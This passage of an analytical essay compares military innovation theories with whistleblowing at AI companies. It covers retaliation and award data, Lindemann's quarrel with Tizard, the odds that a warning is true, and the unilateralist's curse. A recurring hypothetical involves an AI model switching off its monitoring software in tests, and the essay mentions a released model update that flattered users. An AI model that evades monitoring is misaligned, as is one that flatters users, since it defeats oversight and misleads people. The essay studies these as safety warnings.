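Posen meant this as an account of doctrine and left the choice of technologies to soldiers, so a dispute about gunsights is a borderline case for it. There are also counterexamples, such as the US Navy's turn after the Cold War from fighting on the open ocean to operating near coasts. *“. . . From the Sea” and Back Again* presents this as a major change of strategy that no politician imposed. But the article also explains that the Navy was adapting to what political leaders already believed, to stay relevant. Posen could answer that the civilians got their way without having to intervene, though almost any reform could then count in his favor.

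Mitchell is harder for him to explain, because Mitchell was a maverick with friends in Congress and still lost. Ivy (1997), in *The Paradoxical Paradigm*, holds Mitchell mainly responsible for the lack of an independent air force between the wars. Mitchell's chief, Mason Patrick, had worked with politicians on a bill for an air corps that would answer only to the secretary of war. Mitchell's attacks hardened opposition in both services, and Congress passed a weaker version. Ivy is partly guessing at what Congress would otherwise have done. Still, a maverick and some sympathetic civilians were clearly not enough, at least while the president sided with the generals.

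### Rosen's promotion paths

Rosen (1994) gives civilians and mavericks much less credit in *Winning the Next War*, first published in 1991. By his definition, a major innovation makes one of a service's main combat arms change how it fights and give up or downgrade an old mission. He argues that respected senior officers bring this about from inside the service. They develop what he calls "a new theory of victory", win the argument for it, and turn it into concrete tasks that people can train for. Then they create a route to promotion for junior officers who practice the new method.

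The promotions matter most. A lieutenant who expects a specialty to end his career at forty will avoid it, however promising it looks, and a service that can't promote its specialists will have none among its admirals twenty years later. According to a review on the publisher's page, Rosen also found that innovation is easier in peace than in war, no harder when money is short, and not much influenced by civilians.

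His peacetime conclusion rests on a sample that Greco (2025), in *Tactical Innovation in the Military*, calls small, including radar, carrier aviation and amphibious assault. If new methods depend on a generation of promotions, the theory also can't easily explain rapid change.

In *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian officer, disputes Rosen's account of how quickly militaries can innovate. Ukrainian units responded to the 2022 invasion with drones that anyone could buy. Small units and volunteers worked out how to use them, and successful methods attracted money and official support. In February 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military. Zhuiko counts this as a major innovation by Rosen's standard, completed in about two years of full-scale war. He thinks Rosen was right about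 how innovation works, but that the limits he described on its speed were those of an older kind of military.

He is probably right about speed. The case is much weaker evidence against Rosen's mechanism, because a separate branch gives drone operators their own commands and promotions. Robert Brovdi, whose unit became the model for the drone forces, later took charge of the whole branch. The case could also support Posen, since President Zelensky ordered the new branch.

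It is also unclear how complete the change was. Matthew Revels and Eric Uribe write in *The Innovation Imperative* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that Ukraine's army adapts quickly but spreads the changes unevenly and still uses outdated doctrine in places. Zhuiko's last position was in strategic communication, so he has some reason to present his side's reforms as finished.

### Grissom and change from below

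According to *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017), Adam Grissom's 2006 review divided research on military innovation into four schools, which looked for the causes of change in civil-military relations, rivalry between services, competition within a service, and culture. Grissom objected that all four concentrated on the top of the organization and neglected what happens in field units.

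Greco gives good examples of what they missed. Floyd Holley, a Marine in Afghanistan, got tired of searching for bombs with a useless metal detector and his bare hands, so he made a hooked pole out of bamboo, duct tape and a farmer's scythe. The Marine Corps mass-produced it and issued it to every unit going to Afghanistan. In 1938 a German battery turned an anti-aircraft gun on attacking tanks, and the gun later became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

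Grissom had identified a gap more than filled it with a theory, and later research found limits to change from below. Griffin describes Nina Kollars's work on soldiers who turned their own trucks into gun trucks. They solved their immediate problem through informal networks, but this didn't necessarily change the army permanently. Sergio Catignani, who studied the British in Afghanistan, found that good improvisation at the front may even reduce the pressure on an institution to learn. A commander whose troops are coping has less reason to rewrite the manual. Revels and Uribe conclude that lasting change needs senior leaders to drive it.

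Vincent Davis came closer to a theory in 1967, when he described the typical advocate of a new idea in the Navy. As Hayes and Smith report it, this advocate is a middle-ranking officer who didn't invent what he promotes but understands it unusually well. He is a zealot and seldom worries about his career. He recruits friends of his own rank first, then senior officers, and goes outside the Navy only as a last resort. He presents his idea as a better way of doing a job the Navy already does.

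### Sims and Moffett as test cases

Sims fits Davis's description very closely, except that he was slightly too junior. Scott had invented the method, Key and Niblack were friends and allies, and Sims wrote to Roosevelt only after the bureaus had failed him. But his case can also support the others.

Posen treats Roosevelt as the civilian who intervened and Sims as his maverick. But according to USNI Blog, Roosevelt only "suggested" putting Sims in charge of gunnery, and Rear Admiral Taylor, at the Bureau of Navigation, had the power to issue the orders. Almost all the senior officers Taylor consulted advised against choosing Sims, saying he was a troublemaker. Taylor overruled them, which makes him look a lot like Rosen's respected insider. Still, a president's suggestion is hard for an admiral to ignore, and Taylor might never have overruled his officers without it.

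The promotion paths in Rosen's theory came too late to start this reform. Gunnery officers began to rise in rank after 1903, when Sims already had his job, so their promotions can explain only why the method lasted. Rosen might also say that the case is outside his theory, because battleships went on fighting battleships with guns and no branch of the Navy lost its mission.

Two smaller cases separate the theories better because each lacks a factor central to one of them. The captain of the *Amphitrite* reformed gunnery training in six months without any politician's involvement, which counts against a strong version of Posen's theory. Fiske had a bureau chief's support for his gun sight in 1892, but captains gained nothing by using it, and it stayed in its box. That favors Rosen's theory, or at least his view that approval from above does little until using the new method helps somebody's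 career.

The gunnery dispute also shows that resistance to a change depends partly on whom it embarrasses, which all of these theories tend to miss. Greco cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson's rule that organizations accept changes that leave their tasks alone and resist those that redefine them. For example, the US Army readily replaced horses with trucks but resisted machine guns, which meant spreading soldiers out and giving up close control of them. By that rule the Navy should have welcomed continuous-aim firing, which was only a better way of doing what gunners already did, but the change embarrassed the Bureau of Ordnance.

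Moffett ought to be Rosen's best case, since carrier aviation is one of the examples Rosen built his theory on. He had more than 35 years in the Navy when he took over the Bureau of Aeronautics, and he staffed it with a mixture of fliers, engineers and experienced ship's officers. Ivy describes the career path he designed, in which by 1925 only Naval Academy graduates with three years at sea could train as naval aviators, and after some years of flying they were supposed to return to ordinary sea duty. Moffett opposed a separate flying corps because he remembered how the old Navy had divided its deck officers from its engineers. "Hell, we won't secede from the Navy," he told a group of fliers, adding that if they were any good they would take it over. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, his bureau also tolerated failed experiments that produced useful information.

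But Congress had created the bureau and written the 1926 law that reserved carrier commands for officers qualified in aviation. Civilian legislation therefore backed the promotion path Rosen describes. Ivy adds that senior officers accepted the bureau largely because they feared losing naval aviation to Mitchell's united air force. Moffett seems to have designed the path and used civilians to protect it. This account is close to Rosen's but gives civilians a considerably larger role, as Posen does.

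It is also unclear how much Moffett's generation had finished by the time war came. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, argues that carriers became the center of the fleet through wartime learning rather than prewar planning or one visionary. In a 1929 exercise, the *Saratoga*'s planes surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal, yet the official evaluation focused on operational shortcomings. In 1939 Admiral Ernest King, himself a flier, was still warning against using carriers for sustained attacks. The Navy lost the *Wasp* and the *Hornet* in the autumn of 1942, before it had a standard way of operating several carriers together. It issued new doctrine in mid-1943, but the system did not work properly until 1944.

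Jones undermines Rosen's claim that major innovation happens mostly in peacetime, but does less damage to Rosen's argument about the promotion path. Of the admirals Jones credits with the wartime reforms, Halsey, Mitscher and Frederick Sherman had qualified as aviators, but Fletcher and Spruance had not.

### The mavericks nobody remembers

All these arguments draw on a record biased toward people who turned out to be right. Nobody has real figures for this bias, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose 100 officers go around their superiors, and 30 of them are right. Historians write about 10 of those 30, because they make good stories, and about 2 of the 70 who were wrong. A reader then finds that 10 of the 12 officers in the record, or 83%, were right, when the true share was 30%.

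Davis could hardly find any advocates in the Navy whose ideas had failed. Hayes and Smith quote him on the "wall of silence" around these people. Even their opponents protected them, and the few he found didn't want to talk. He therefore couldn't compare winning methods with losing ones or say how much an advocate risked. He also noted that opponents are useful because they stop bad ideas, but a record made up mostly of good ideas hides this.

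*Delegate to Innovate* (Clare, 2026) argues that the secretary of defense should give one capable leader full authority over a new weapon and protect that leader from the rest of the Pentagon. Its case studies are Admiral Hyman Rickover's nuclear submarines and General Bernard Schriever's long-range missiles. Both men had such authority and delivered in about five years. The argument is plausible, but judging how well the method works would also require studying leaders who got the same authority and wasted it. Moffett, for example, had his own bureau for twelve years and used some of that freedom to build airships.

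Disasters also bias the record, because outsiders mostly learn about an overruled warning when something terrible follows. This makes managers who overrule warnings look worse than they are. If *Challenger* had landed safely, Boisjoly's memo would probably still be private. NASA's 2006 launch over the objections of its chief engineer is a rare recorded case in which the flight landed safely.

A fair sample would have to select warnings without regard to how they turned out. If enough records survive, a historian could choose at random from the letters of complaint about equipment sent to the Bureau of Ordnance between 1890 and 1910. Engineers who didn't know the author or the outcome would judge whether each complaint was sound on the evidence available at the time. The historian would then record the channel, the sponsor and what the bureau had done five years later, including the many cases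 where it had done nothing. The same could be done with a company's hotline reports. Finding the warnings that nobody sent would require a confidential survey of staff.

Comparing channels would also take many cases. If one channel led to a correction for 30% of sound warnings and another for 50%, a researcher would need about 90 sound warnings from each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The table above has twelve cases spread over about ten channels. It can show that a method has worked, such as an admiral breaking a deadlock with a fishing net, but not how often it works.

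### Where an AI company differs

Roosevelt commanded the Navy, so he could bring Sims home and have him put in charge of what he was complaining about. Nobody outside a private AI company can make that kind of appointment. A government can pass a law, demand documents or refuse a contract, but an American president can't normally appoint a worried researcher to run OpenAI's release tests. The nearest equivalent to Roosevelt is the company's own board, which is where Aschenbrenner went. Posen's civilians would therefore have to act through general rules, which take longer than an order to one officer.

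The evidence also differs. Anyone could count the holes in Sims's targets, and the torpedoes had already failed to explode. Many AI warnings concern harms that haven't happened and might never happen. A researcher can measure how often a model disables its monitoring software in a test, but has to argue that this behavior could lead to a disaster. Boisjoly also had to extrapolate, because no shuttle had flown in such cold, but he could explain physically how a stiff ring would fail. Historians can now say that Sims was right, but nobody can yet tell which of the most serious AI warnings are right.

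AI companies also make in weeks the kinds of decisions that took the Navy years. Even Lockwood's net test, about the fastest independent one in these cases, took nearly two months to change the Navy's instructions. Unlike with a shuttle launch, however, a company can withdraw a software release, as OpenAI did within days when its update flattered users. Withdrawal helps little if the harm is quick or other people already have copies of the model.

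Companies learn faster than armed services in some respects. Greco points out that a private firm gets constant feedback from its customers through revenue and profit, while a military at peace has no comparable signal. This feedback works well for revealing faults that customers dislike. But customers liked the flattery, at least at first, and a danger to people who aren't customers may not affect revenue.

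An AI researcher can join a rival, as Coxon did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, whereas Sims couldn't resign and take his hit counts to the Royal Navy. This gives staff some bargaining power, because managers don't want to lose them. But when the most worried people leave, the remaining staff are less worried on average and less likely to object next time. Movement between companies also weakens Rosen's mechanism. The military services promote almost entirely from within, so an officer who wants to become an admiral has to care what the Navy rewards. But an AI company can hire its next head of research from a competitor, and an engineer who dislikes the promotion rules can find another employer.

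Finally, the person at the top may already agree with the warning. The chief of the Bureau of Ordnance said that continuous-aim firing was impossible, so in principle a good demonstration could have changed his mind. Anthropic's chief executive, by contrast, signed a public statement that AI progress might outrun people's ability to control it. Another alarming test result may not change much for an executive who accepts the danger but expects a competitor to release a similar model anyway. Evidence that the competitor is further behind than everyone thinks, or would also agree to wait, might change the decision, but a junior engineer seldom has any. Competition can also be an excuse. One way to check is to see whether the executive also refuses precautions that would hardly slow the company down, such as giving written answers to staff who object, because competition wouldn't justify that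 refusal.

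## What speaking up costs and pays

Sims received command of a battleship after going over his superiors' heads, and Boisjoly never returned to Thiokol after he testified. Individual careers can't show what usually happens to people who speak up, so researchers have tried to count outcomes across many cases, mostly by studying people who exposed fraud. Fraud is already illegal and usually leaves documents, so it is easier to prove than a danger from an AI model. But people who report either one risk their jobs and friendships.

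### Who loses a job

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who first exposed each major fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed a few special types of suit and any that looked frivolous, such as those dismissed or settled for under $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read roughly 800 news articles on each.

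Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152 (17%), more than auditors (16) or the SEC (10) did. The public learned the employee's name in 17 cases. In 14 of those (82%), the employee was fired, quit under pressure or lost much of their responsibility. The account of what happened usually came from the employee.

The 82% is a rough figure. One executive, Donald McLendon, accounts for more than one of the 17 cases. Another of the 14 was a new chief executive who resigned after forcing his company to reveal its problems and was running a different company within a year. But one of the three people who officially kept their positions claimed to have lost $19 million, partly through losing a job.

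Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the range allows for unclear cases). Speaking up harmed the careers of 43–57%, made little difference to 23–40% and helped 17–30%. Those it helped include Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from a settlement with a power company she had never worked for.

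Ordinary reports seem much safer. In a 2011 survey of American workers cited by the CFA Institute, 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had faced retaliation. Most of those reports never appeared in a newspaper, and many were probably about minor matters.

Retaliation also helps create famous cases, because someone whose company fires her has less to lose by going public. Dyck and colleagues couldn't always tell whether an employee had lost a job for speaking up or had spoken up to avenge losing it. The 22% is therefore a better guide for an engineer who raises a problem at a launch meeting, and the higher figures are a better guide for one who takes it to the press, though none of these figures come from AI companies.

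### What the company gains

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied whether companies benefit from internal reports. They used data from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems, on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

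They had quantified this in an earlier draft, which they summarized in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018). Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher, a moderately large difference, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

The finding is fairly surprising, because the most obvious bias in the data would have produced the opposite result. Badly run companies could be expected to have more of everything, including reports and lawsuits. Still, the hotlines may not be the cause. The companies that used them most were older, more profitable and better governed, and might have gotten into less trouble anyway. Welch makes a similar point in the trade magazine Financial Advisor, saying that larger and more profitable firms have more money to spend on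 governance. Nobody has run a proper test, which would give some companies a better hotline at random.

The result is also hard to apply to AI. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. Rapidly growing firms used their hotlines less, according to Stubben and Welch as quoted in the magazine *Internal Auditor*, and frontier AI developers have grown very rapidly. A hotline could even do harm if reports lead to no action. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, warn that companies that preach zero tolerance without practicing it might make matters worse.

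### Why the sum comes out wrong

Priya, the engineer whose model switched off its monitoring software in 12 of 200 trials, can compare what she risks with what others might gain. Suppose she would lose $1 million in shares and pay if her company dismissed her, and that taking her result to the board carries a 20% chance of dismissal. Her expected loss is

0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000.

Suppose also that her warning has a 1% chance of preventing an accident that would do $1 billion in damage, and that delaying the release costs $4 million. The expected gain to everyone else is

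0.01 × $1,000,000,000 − $4,000,000 = $6,000,000.

The country is much better off if Priya speaks, but the gain is about two cents for each of 340 million Americans, so she would give up $200,000 and get back two cents. On these invented figures, she should speak only if she values a dollar that goes to strangers at more than about three cents of her own money. That doesn't take much altruism, which may be why some people do come forward. Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied had acted partly from moral motives.

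She is also unlikely to get any credit. Her warning prevents an accident in one case out of 100, but in all 100 her colleagues see a late release and no accident, and the $4 million appears in the accounts.

### The stakes at an AI company

Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as unvested equity, shares earned only by staying. OpenAI promised not to take back vested shares after Kokotajlo gave up his claim, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that dismissed staff could still lose lucrative future payouts. A confidentiality agreement makes this worse because it may stop a researcher from telling her next employer exactly why she left.

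Foreign researchers who lose their jobs may also have to leave the United States. Someone on an H-1B visa generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which are meant for people who help with criminal investigations. Those could help someone who reports chip smuggling, but probably not a researcher whose evidence concerns a danger that is legal.

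The job market is small too. Beri and Baker call the AI industry relatively tight-knit and cite Aschenbrenner's remarks about the San Francisco rumor mill. Social pressure discouraged at least 47% of the whistleblowers in their sample. Outside testers have even less security than staff. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, thought the testing was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He says in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he took these concerns to OpenAI's board and that the company then dropped him from the testing program.

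Auditors have a similar problem. In the fraud study, companies replaced their auditor in half of the 16 cases where the auditor exposed the fraud, compared with about 15% of all cases that outsiders or employees exposed. An evaluator such as METR might reasonably worry about being replaced too.

But rivals badly want to hire AI researchers, an advantage that most of the fraud whistleblowers lacked. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. People with good job prospects elsewhere risk less by speaking up. Among the stock analysts covering companies in the fraud study, half of those who exposed a fraud already held a top industry ranking, compared with about 10% of the rest. The junior people who run the tests have less of this protection, and a rival may hesitate to hire someone who has just embarrassed an employer.

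AIWI collected the cases of six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies, whose outcomes varied widely. Three founded organizations that work to hold AI companies accountable, and one still works for the company he criticized. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

### What AI employees know about their options

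AIWI has also surveyed people inside frontier AI developers. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Labenz that 55% of respondents at companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy didn't know it existed. More than 90% couldn't name an organization that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk, and none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

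Koch gave percentages but not the number of respondents, so the figures could be very imprecise. If 20 people answered the question about policies, 55% would be 11 of them, and the true share could plausibly be between 32% and 77%. AIWI also found many respondents through its own network. They have probably thought about whistleblowing more than their colleagues, so ignorance may be more widespread among staff in general than the survey suggests. Distrust may be milder, because people who are content with their employer have less reason to answer. The survey also predates California's SB 53.

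The insiders' comments in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* are informative whatever the sample. One insider didn't know the company's procedures well and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly." Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination," which a law against dismissal does little to prevent. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) likewise reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety because they feared for their reputations.

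In a newer survey, AIWI and Coventry University ask staff at six companies about barriers to speaking up. It includes questions that only an insider could easily answer, to screen out impostors. They were still collecting responses when AIWI described the survey, so the 55% figure, though weak, is the best available.

### Cash awards

A government can give Priya more reason to speak up by paying her. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can collect 15–30% of the money it recovers. This applies mainly in industries that sell to the government, such as healthcare, so Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare with other industries. Employees exposed 7 of 17 healthcare frauds (41%) but 19 of 135 elsewhere (14%). The difference remained after they allowed for regulation and for the number of management layers in each industry. Money probably brings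 people forward, though seven cases are too few to be conclusive. The three settled awards in the sample, of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, took between five and ten years.

Dyck and colleagues tested the usual objection that large rewards attract weak or opportunistic claims, and found that a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. They print the healthcare share as 37%, but their own counts, 13 of 30, give 43%. The share in other industries was 58%. This evidence is only indirect, because shareholders' lawyers filed those suits and the comparison leaves out employees' own unsuccessful claims.

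The SEC's award program gives a better idea of the burden. The agency pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In the 2024 fiscal year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. Cases take years, so those awards were mostly for earlier tips. Many of the tips that didn't lead to awards may have been sincere but too vague. Staff still had to read them all, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate of 30 to 50 people for this work, which is at least about 500 tips each per year.

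Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how many of them lead to fines. If companies expected to be fined whether or not they obeyed the law, they would have less reason to obey it. Screening tips carefully prevents this, but an AI office would need people who can tell a dangerous test result from a harmless one, and those people are scarce and expensive.

Awards may also draw reports away from the company. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of hotline reports after Congress created the SEC's awards in 2010. Something else may have caused the drop, and according to AIWI, about three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter internally. Bigus and Momsen (2023) conclude in their research review, *Whistleblowing*, that rewards strengthen the incentive to report but may have unwanted side effects.

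For AI safety, the larger difficulty is that awards come out of fines. If Priya's company has broken no law, there is no fine, so she gets no award to replace her shares. Even if the company were fined $1 million, she would get at most 30%, or $300,000. Beri and Baker therefore want higher penalties or a larger percentage, but never the whole fine, because a company and a whistleblower could then conspire to break the law and share the award.

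### Back pay, legal funds and protected shares

Job protection alone has a poor record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened it for employees who report fraud, yet the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13% afterward. The second figure is based on five cases, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the hoped-for increase. Dyck and colleagues suggest that protecting employees' current jobs doesn't protect them from ostracism or get them promoted. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of *Time* and received a settlement, but he said he wouldn't speak up if he had the choice again.

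Back pay has the same weakness and arrives only after a legal fight. Double back pay, as in Senator Grassley's bill, would be worth a good deal to someone paid mostly in salary but much less to a researcher paid mostly in shares, unless a court counted the shares as pay.

Legal funds help earlier, and they don't depend on winning. AIWI connects insiders with free lawyers and can sometimes arrange money for legal costs. Its Third Opinion service lets them anonymously ask an independent expert a question without revealing confidential information, which should help the half who don't trust their own judgment of a risk. It may also stop some false alarms before anyone reports them. Koch thinks the people facing the most critical decisions could number in the dozens. Setting aside $300,000 each for 50 of them would cost $15 million, less than a sixth of one of those reported signing bonuses.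 A legal fund can't replace a lost career, but it is cheap and has few obvious drawbacks.

Protected equity would most directly address what Priya stands to lose. A company could agree that if it dismisses someone soon after a good-faith safety report, her shares keep vesting until an outside arbitrator has decided why. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file a report to keep the shares, a worry Stubben and Welch also mention about hotlines. Limiting the protection to a year and excluding reports made after a documented performance warning would remove much of the temptation, but managers could then issue such warnings to people they suspect are about to report something. Nobody seems to have measured how well this remedy works.

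### Promoting people whose warnings were sound

Promotion could offset the less visible penalties that the other remedies miss, and Rosen's work on promotion paths suggests that it can change what junior people are willing to do. *The Innovator's Burden* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by Lieutenant Colonel William Murray, proposes protected military careers for "disruptors and contrarians", who should be as likely to advance as officers with perfect maintenance records. Murray would also reward leaders who listen to dissent. His historical examples, such as Billy Mitchell, again include only people he considers vindicated.

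A company would also have to decide which warnings were sound. If it waits for an accident to prove somebody right, it will promote only people whose warnings it ignored, because acting on a warning can prevent the accident. It would do better to reward findings that an independent test confirms. Priya would then get credit if another team also saw the model switch off its monitor in roughly 6% of trials, even if the company fixed the fault before release.

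## When the person going around the hierarchy is wrong

In July 1935 the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann joined the committee of scientists that advised Britain's Air Ministry on stopping bombers. He wanted to drop aerial mines, small bombs hanging by wires from parachutes, in front of attacking planes so that the mines would explode when a wing caught them. He also wanted to detect bombers by their infrared radiation. The committee, led by the chemist Henry Tizard, had already decided to concentrate on radar. When it wouldn't give his ideas the priority he wanted, Lindemann complained to Winston Churchill.

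Lindemann was a well-connected adviser, not a junior. He had known Churchill since 1921. Churchill was out of office and attacking the government's air policy, and the prime minister hoped to quiet him with a place on the senior committee that supervised Tizard's. Churchill accepted on condition that Lindemann join Tizard's committee. Lindemann could therefore go over his colleagues' heads and get a hearing whenever he liked.

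### A year on Tizard's committee

*Gentlemanly professionals within the Civil Service* (Chaston, 1997) gives the fullest account from the archives. The committee did try Lindemann's ideas. It spent much of its first meeting with him on the parachute mines, paid for infrared experiments at his laboratory that autumn, and approved a small program on mines in December. The infrared results were unpromising. Lindemann kept arguing for both ideas and passed news of the committee's failures to Churchill, who circulated a paper in June 1936 attacking the committee for neglecting the mines.

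In *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, a letter written that month, Tizard told Lindemann that he was welcome to discuss the work with Churchill if this produced new ideas, but that if it produced only ill-founded criticism, "the only effect of your actions is to retard progress." In July Tizard asked him to set out his scheme in detail on paper so that the others could judge it. Five days later Lindemann received the committee's draft report with three days to comment, which he found intolerable. Two members resigned rather than go on working with him, and the air minister re-formed the committee without him.

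C. P. Snow, a novelist and former civil servant, made the quarrel between Tizard and Lindemann famous in lectures at Harvard. He contrasted Tizard, who worked inside the civil service, with Lindemann, who relied on social connections and Churchill's friendship (The Harvard Crimson, 1960). Snow suggested that if Churchill had come to power earlier, Lindemann would have stopped radar and Germany would have won the war. Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, called this "nonsense" and said that Lindemann had supported radar all along (The Harvard Crimson, *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann*). Chaston also accuses Snow of distorting the record.

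The committee's minutes support Snow a little. In October 1935 they record Lindemann "trying to crab" radar because an enemy might jam it. Jamming was a real risk, though, and Lindemann later told Churchill that radar was the only work making satisfactory progress. The Harvard Crimson reported that Snow conceded in 1962 that Lindemann might have seen radar's importance from the start, but insisted that he had put his own gimmicks first. This milder charge fits the evidence better. American Heritage's *Whose Radar?* (2025), a letter critical of Lindemann, says that the mines wasted a lot of time and money.

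Lindemann also had a good argument that the responsible office was judging its own work, but someone can be right about that and still be wrong about what the office should build. In January 1935, before he joined the committee, he complained to Churchill that Tizard and another member drew salaries from the Air Ministry (Churchill Archives Centre catalog, 1935). He wanted a committee that could run its own experiments. Sims could have made the same complaint about the Bureau of Ordnance.

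By 1942 Churchill was prime minister, and Lindemann, now Lord Cherwell, was his closest scientific adviser. Lindemann wrote a paper estimating that bombers could destroy half the houses in Germany's larger towns in about 18 months. Jardine (2012), in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, retells Snow's account, in which Tizard checked the arithmetic and found the estimate five times too high, but didn't have Lindemann's influence with Churchill. In the same account, a survey after the war found the estimate ten times too high.

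Langworth, a writer on Churchill, defends Lindemann in *Frederick Lindemann*, answering that the cabinet had approved the bombing policy in February, before Lindemann's paper of 30 March, and that Lindemann himself had brought several of his critics to Churchill's attention. If so, Lindemann's error reinforced a decision more than it caused one. Snow's broader warning, that it is dangerous for any scientist to be the only one among nonscientists, doesn't depend on the dates. In 1936 other scientists and a minister could overrule Lindemann, so his mistakes mainly caused delay and bad feeling, but with the same access and less review they could have done far more harm.

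### How likely a warning is to be true

Priya's managers can't tell in advance whether she is another Boisjoly or another Lindemann, but they can estimate how often warnings like hers are right. Suppose that 2% of a company's releases are dangerous, and that staff raise warnings about 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 releases, 20 are dangerous and 16 of those draw a warning, while 980 are safe and 98 of those draw one too. The chance that a release with a warning is dangerous is

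16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 0.14.

So about six warnings in seven are false alarms, even though the staff are fairly good judges. Safe releases are so much more common than unsafe ones that even a small error rate on them produces most of the warnings.

Now suppose the company runs a second, independent test with the same error rates on all 114 releases.

| What the company knows | Dangerous releases | Safe releases | Chance of danger |
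|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Staff have raised a warning | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| The second test also finds danger | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
| The second test finds nothing | 3.2 | 88.2 | 3.5% |

The increase to 57% depends on the second test's errors having different causes from the first's. If Priya's monitoring software wrongly records that it has been switched off, another team using the same software will repeat her error, and their agreement will add almost no evidence.

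The result also depends heavily on the share of releases that are dangerous, and the 2% used here is invented. If 10% of releases were dangerous, a warning would mean a 47% chance of danger. If only 0.2% were, the chance would be less than 2%. Two managers can therefore agree about Priya's competence and still disagree about her warning because they started with different estimates of how often releases are dangerous.

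A 14% chance is often enough to justify waiting. On the figures from Priya's choice, the second test costs $4 million in delay, and a dangerous release does $1 billion in damage. The test catches 80% of real dangers, so if the company fixes what it finds, the expected saving is

0.14 × 0.8 × $1,000,000,000 ≈ $112 million.

On these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the possible damage exceeds about $36 million, or nine times the cost of the delay. If the worst outcome would cost only $10 million, the expected saving from waiting would be about $1.1 million, less than the delay's cost of about $4 million, so the company should release the model and fix the fault later. A manager who demands proof before delaying treats both cases the same way.

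### Two hundred people who can each act alone

Suppose that 200 employees know a method for making a model help with a weapon. Each could publish it to force the company to act, and publishing it would in fact do more harm than good. Each of them judges this correctly with probability 99%. If they decide independently and act on their own judgment, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is

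1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia, but only one had to misjudge the result for it to happen. Thomas Austin, a landowner, had a dozen or two shipped there in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

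Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, so good motives don't prevent the problem. The model assumes that people's errors are independent. Shared views matter here, as they did among Marta's managers, because if all 200 people thought exactly alike, the chance would be only 1%. The true figure for a real company is between 1% and the model's figure.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies for the unilateralist's curse. People can share their reasoning before anyone acts. They can act only when the benefit looks large, and set the bar higher when more people could act. In one worked example with four people, the benefit should look at least as big as the typical error in their estimates. The third remedy is to defer to the group, through an existing institution or a vote.

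Even one reviewer helps a great deal, provided the reviewer isn't the colleague most likely to agree. If each employee first had to persuade a colleague picked at random, who also has a 1% chance of misjudging, the chance of a wrongful publication would fall from 87% to about 2%. But if employees could search all 200 for an ally, a wrongful publication would need only two people who had made the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 60%.

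The obvious objection is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember mainly the leaks that turned out well. They also concede that where something else already discourages people from acting alone, more conformity could make matters worse.

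In most companies, people are less likely to report a danger when they know that others could report it. Suppose five engineers know about a real danger, and each would report it with probability 50% if nobody else knew. If each were still that likely to report it when all five knew, the chance that at least one would do so is 97%. But if each assumes that one of the others will speak, and the probability drops to 5%, that chance is only 23%. Warning these engineers about the unilateralist's curse would be bad advice, because they are already too unlikely to report the danger.

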